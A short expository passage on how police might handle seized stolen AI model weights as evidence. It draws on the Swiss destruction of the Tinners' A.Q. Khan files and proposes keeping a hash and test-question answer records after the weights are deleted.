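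Police who seize a stolen model have to decide whether to keep or destroy it, because the evidence is a working copy. The Swiss government ordered the destruction of the Tinners' files before their trial, which removed one source of warhead designs. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* warned that this might harm the prosecution. Albright pointed out that defence lawyers could claim the missing files would have cleared their clients. With a stolen model, investigators could avoid part of this dilemma by deleting the weights before the trial and keeping a hash, a short code calculated from the file, along with records of the model's answers to test questions. A court could use these to confirm which file the police had found.
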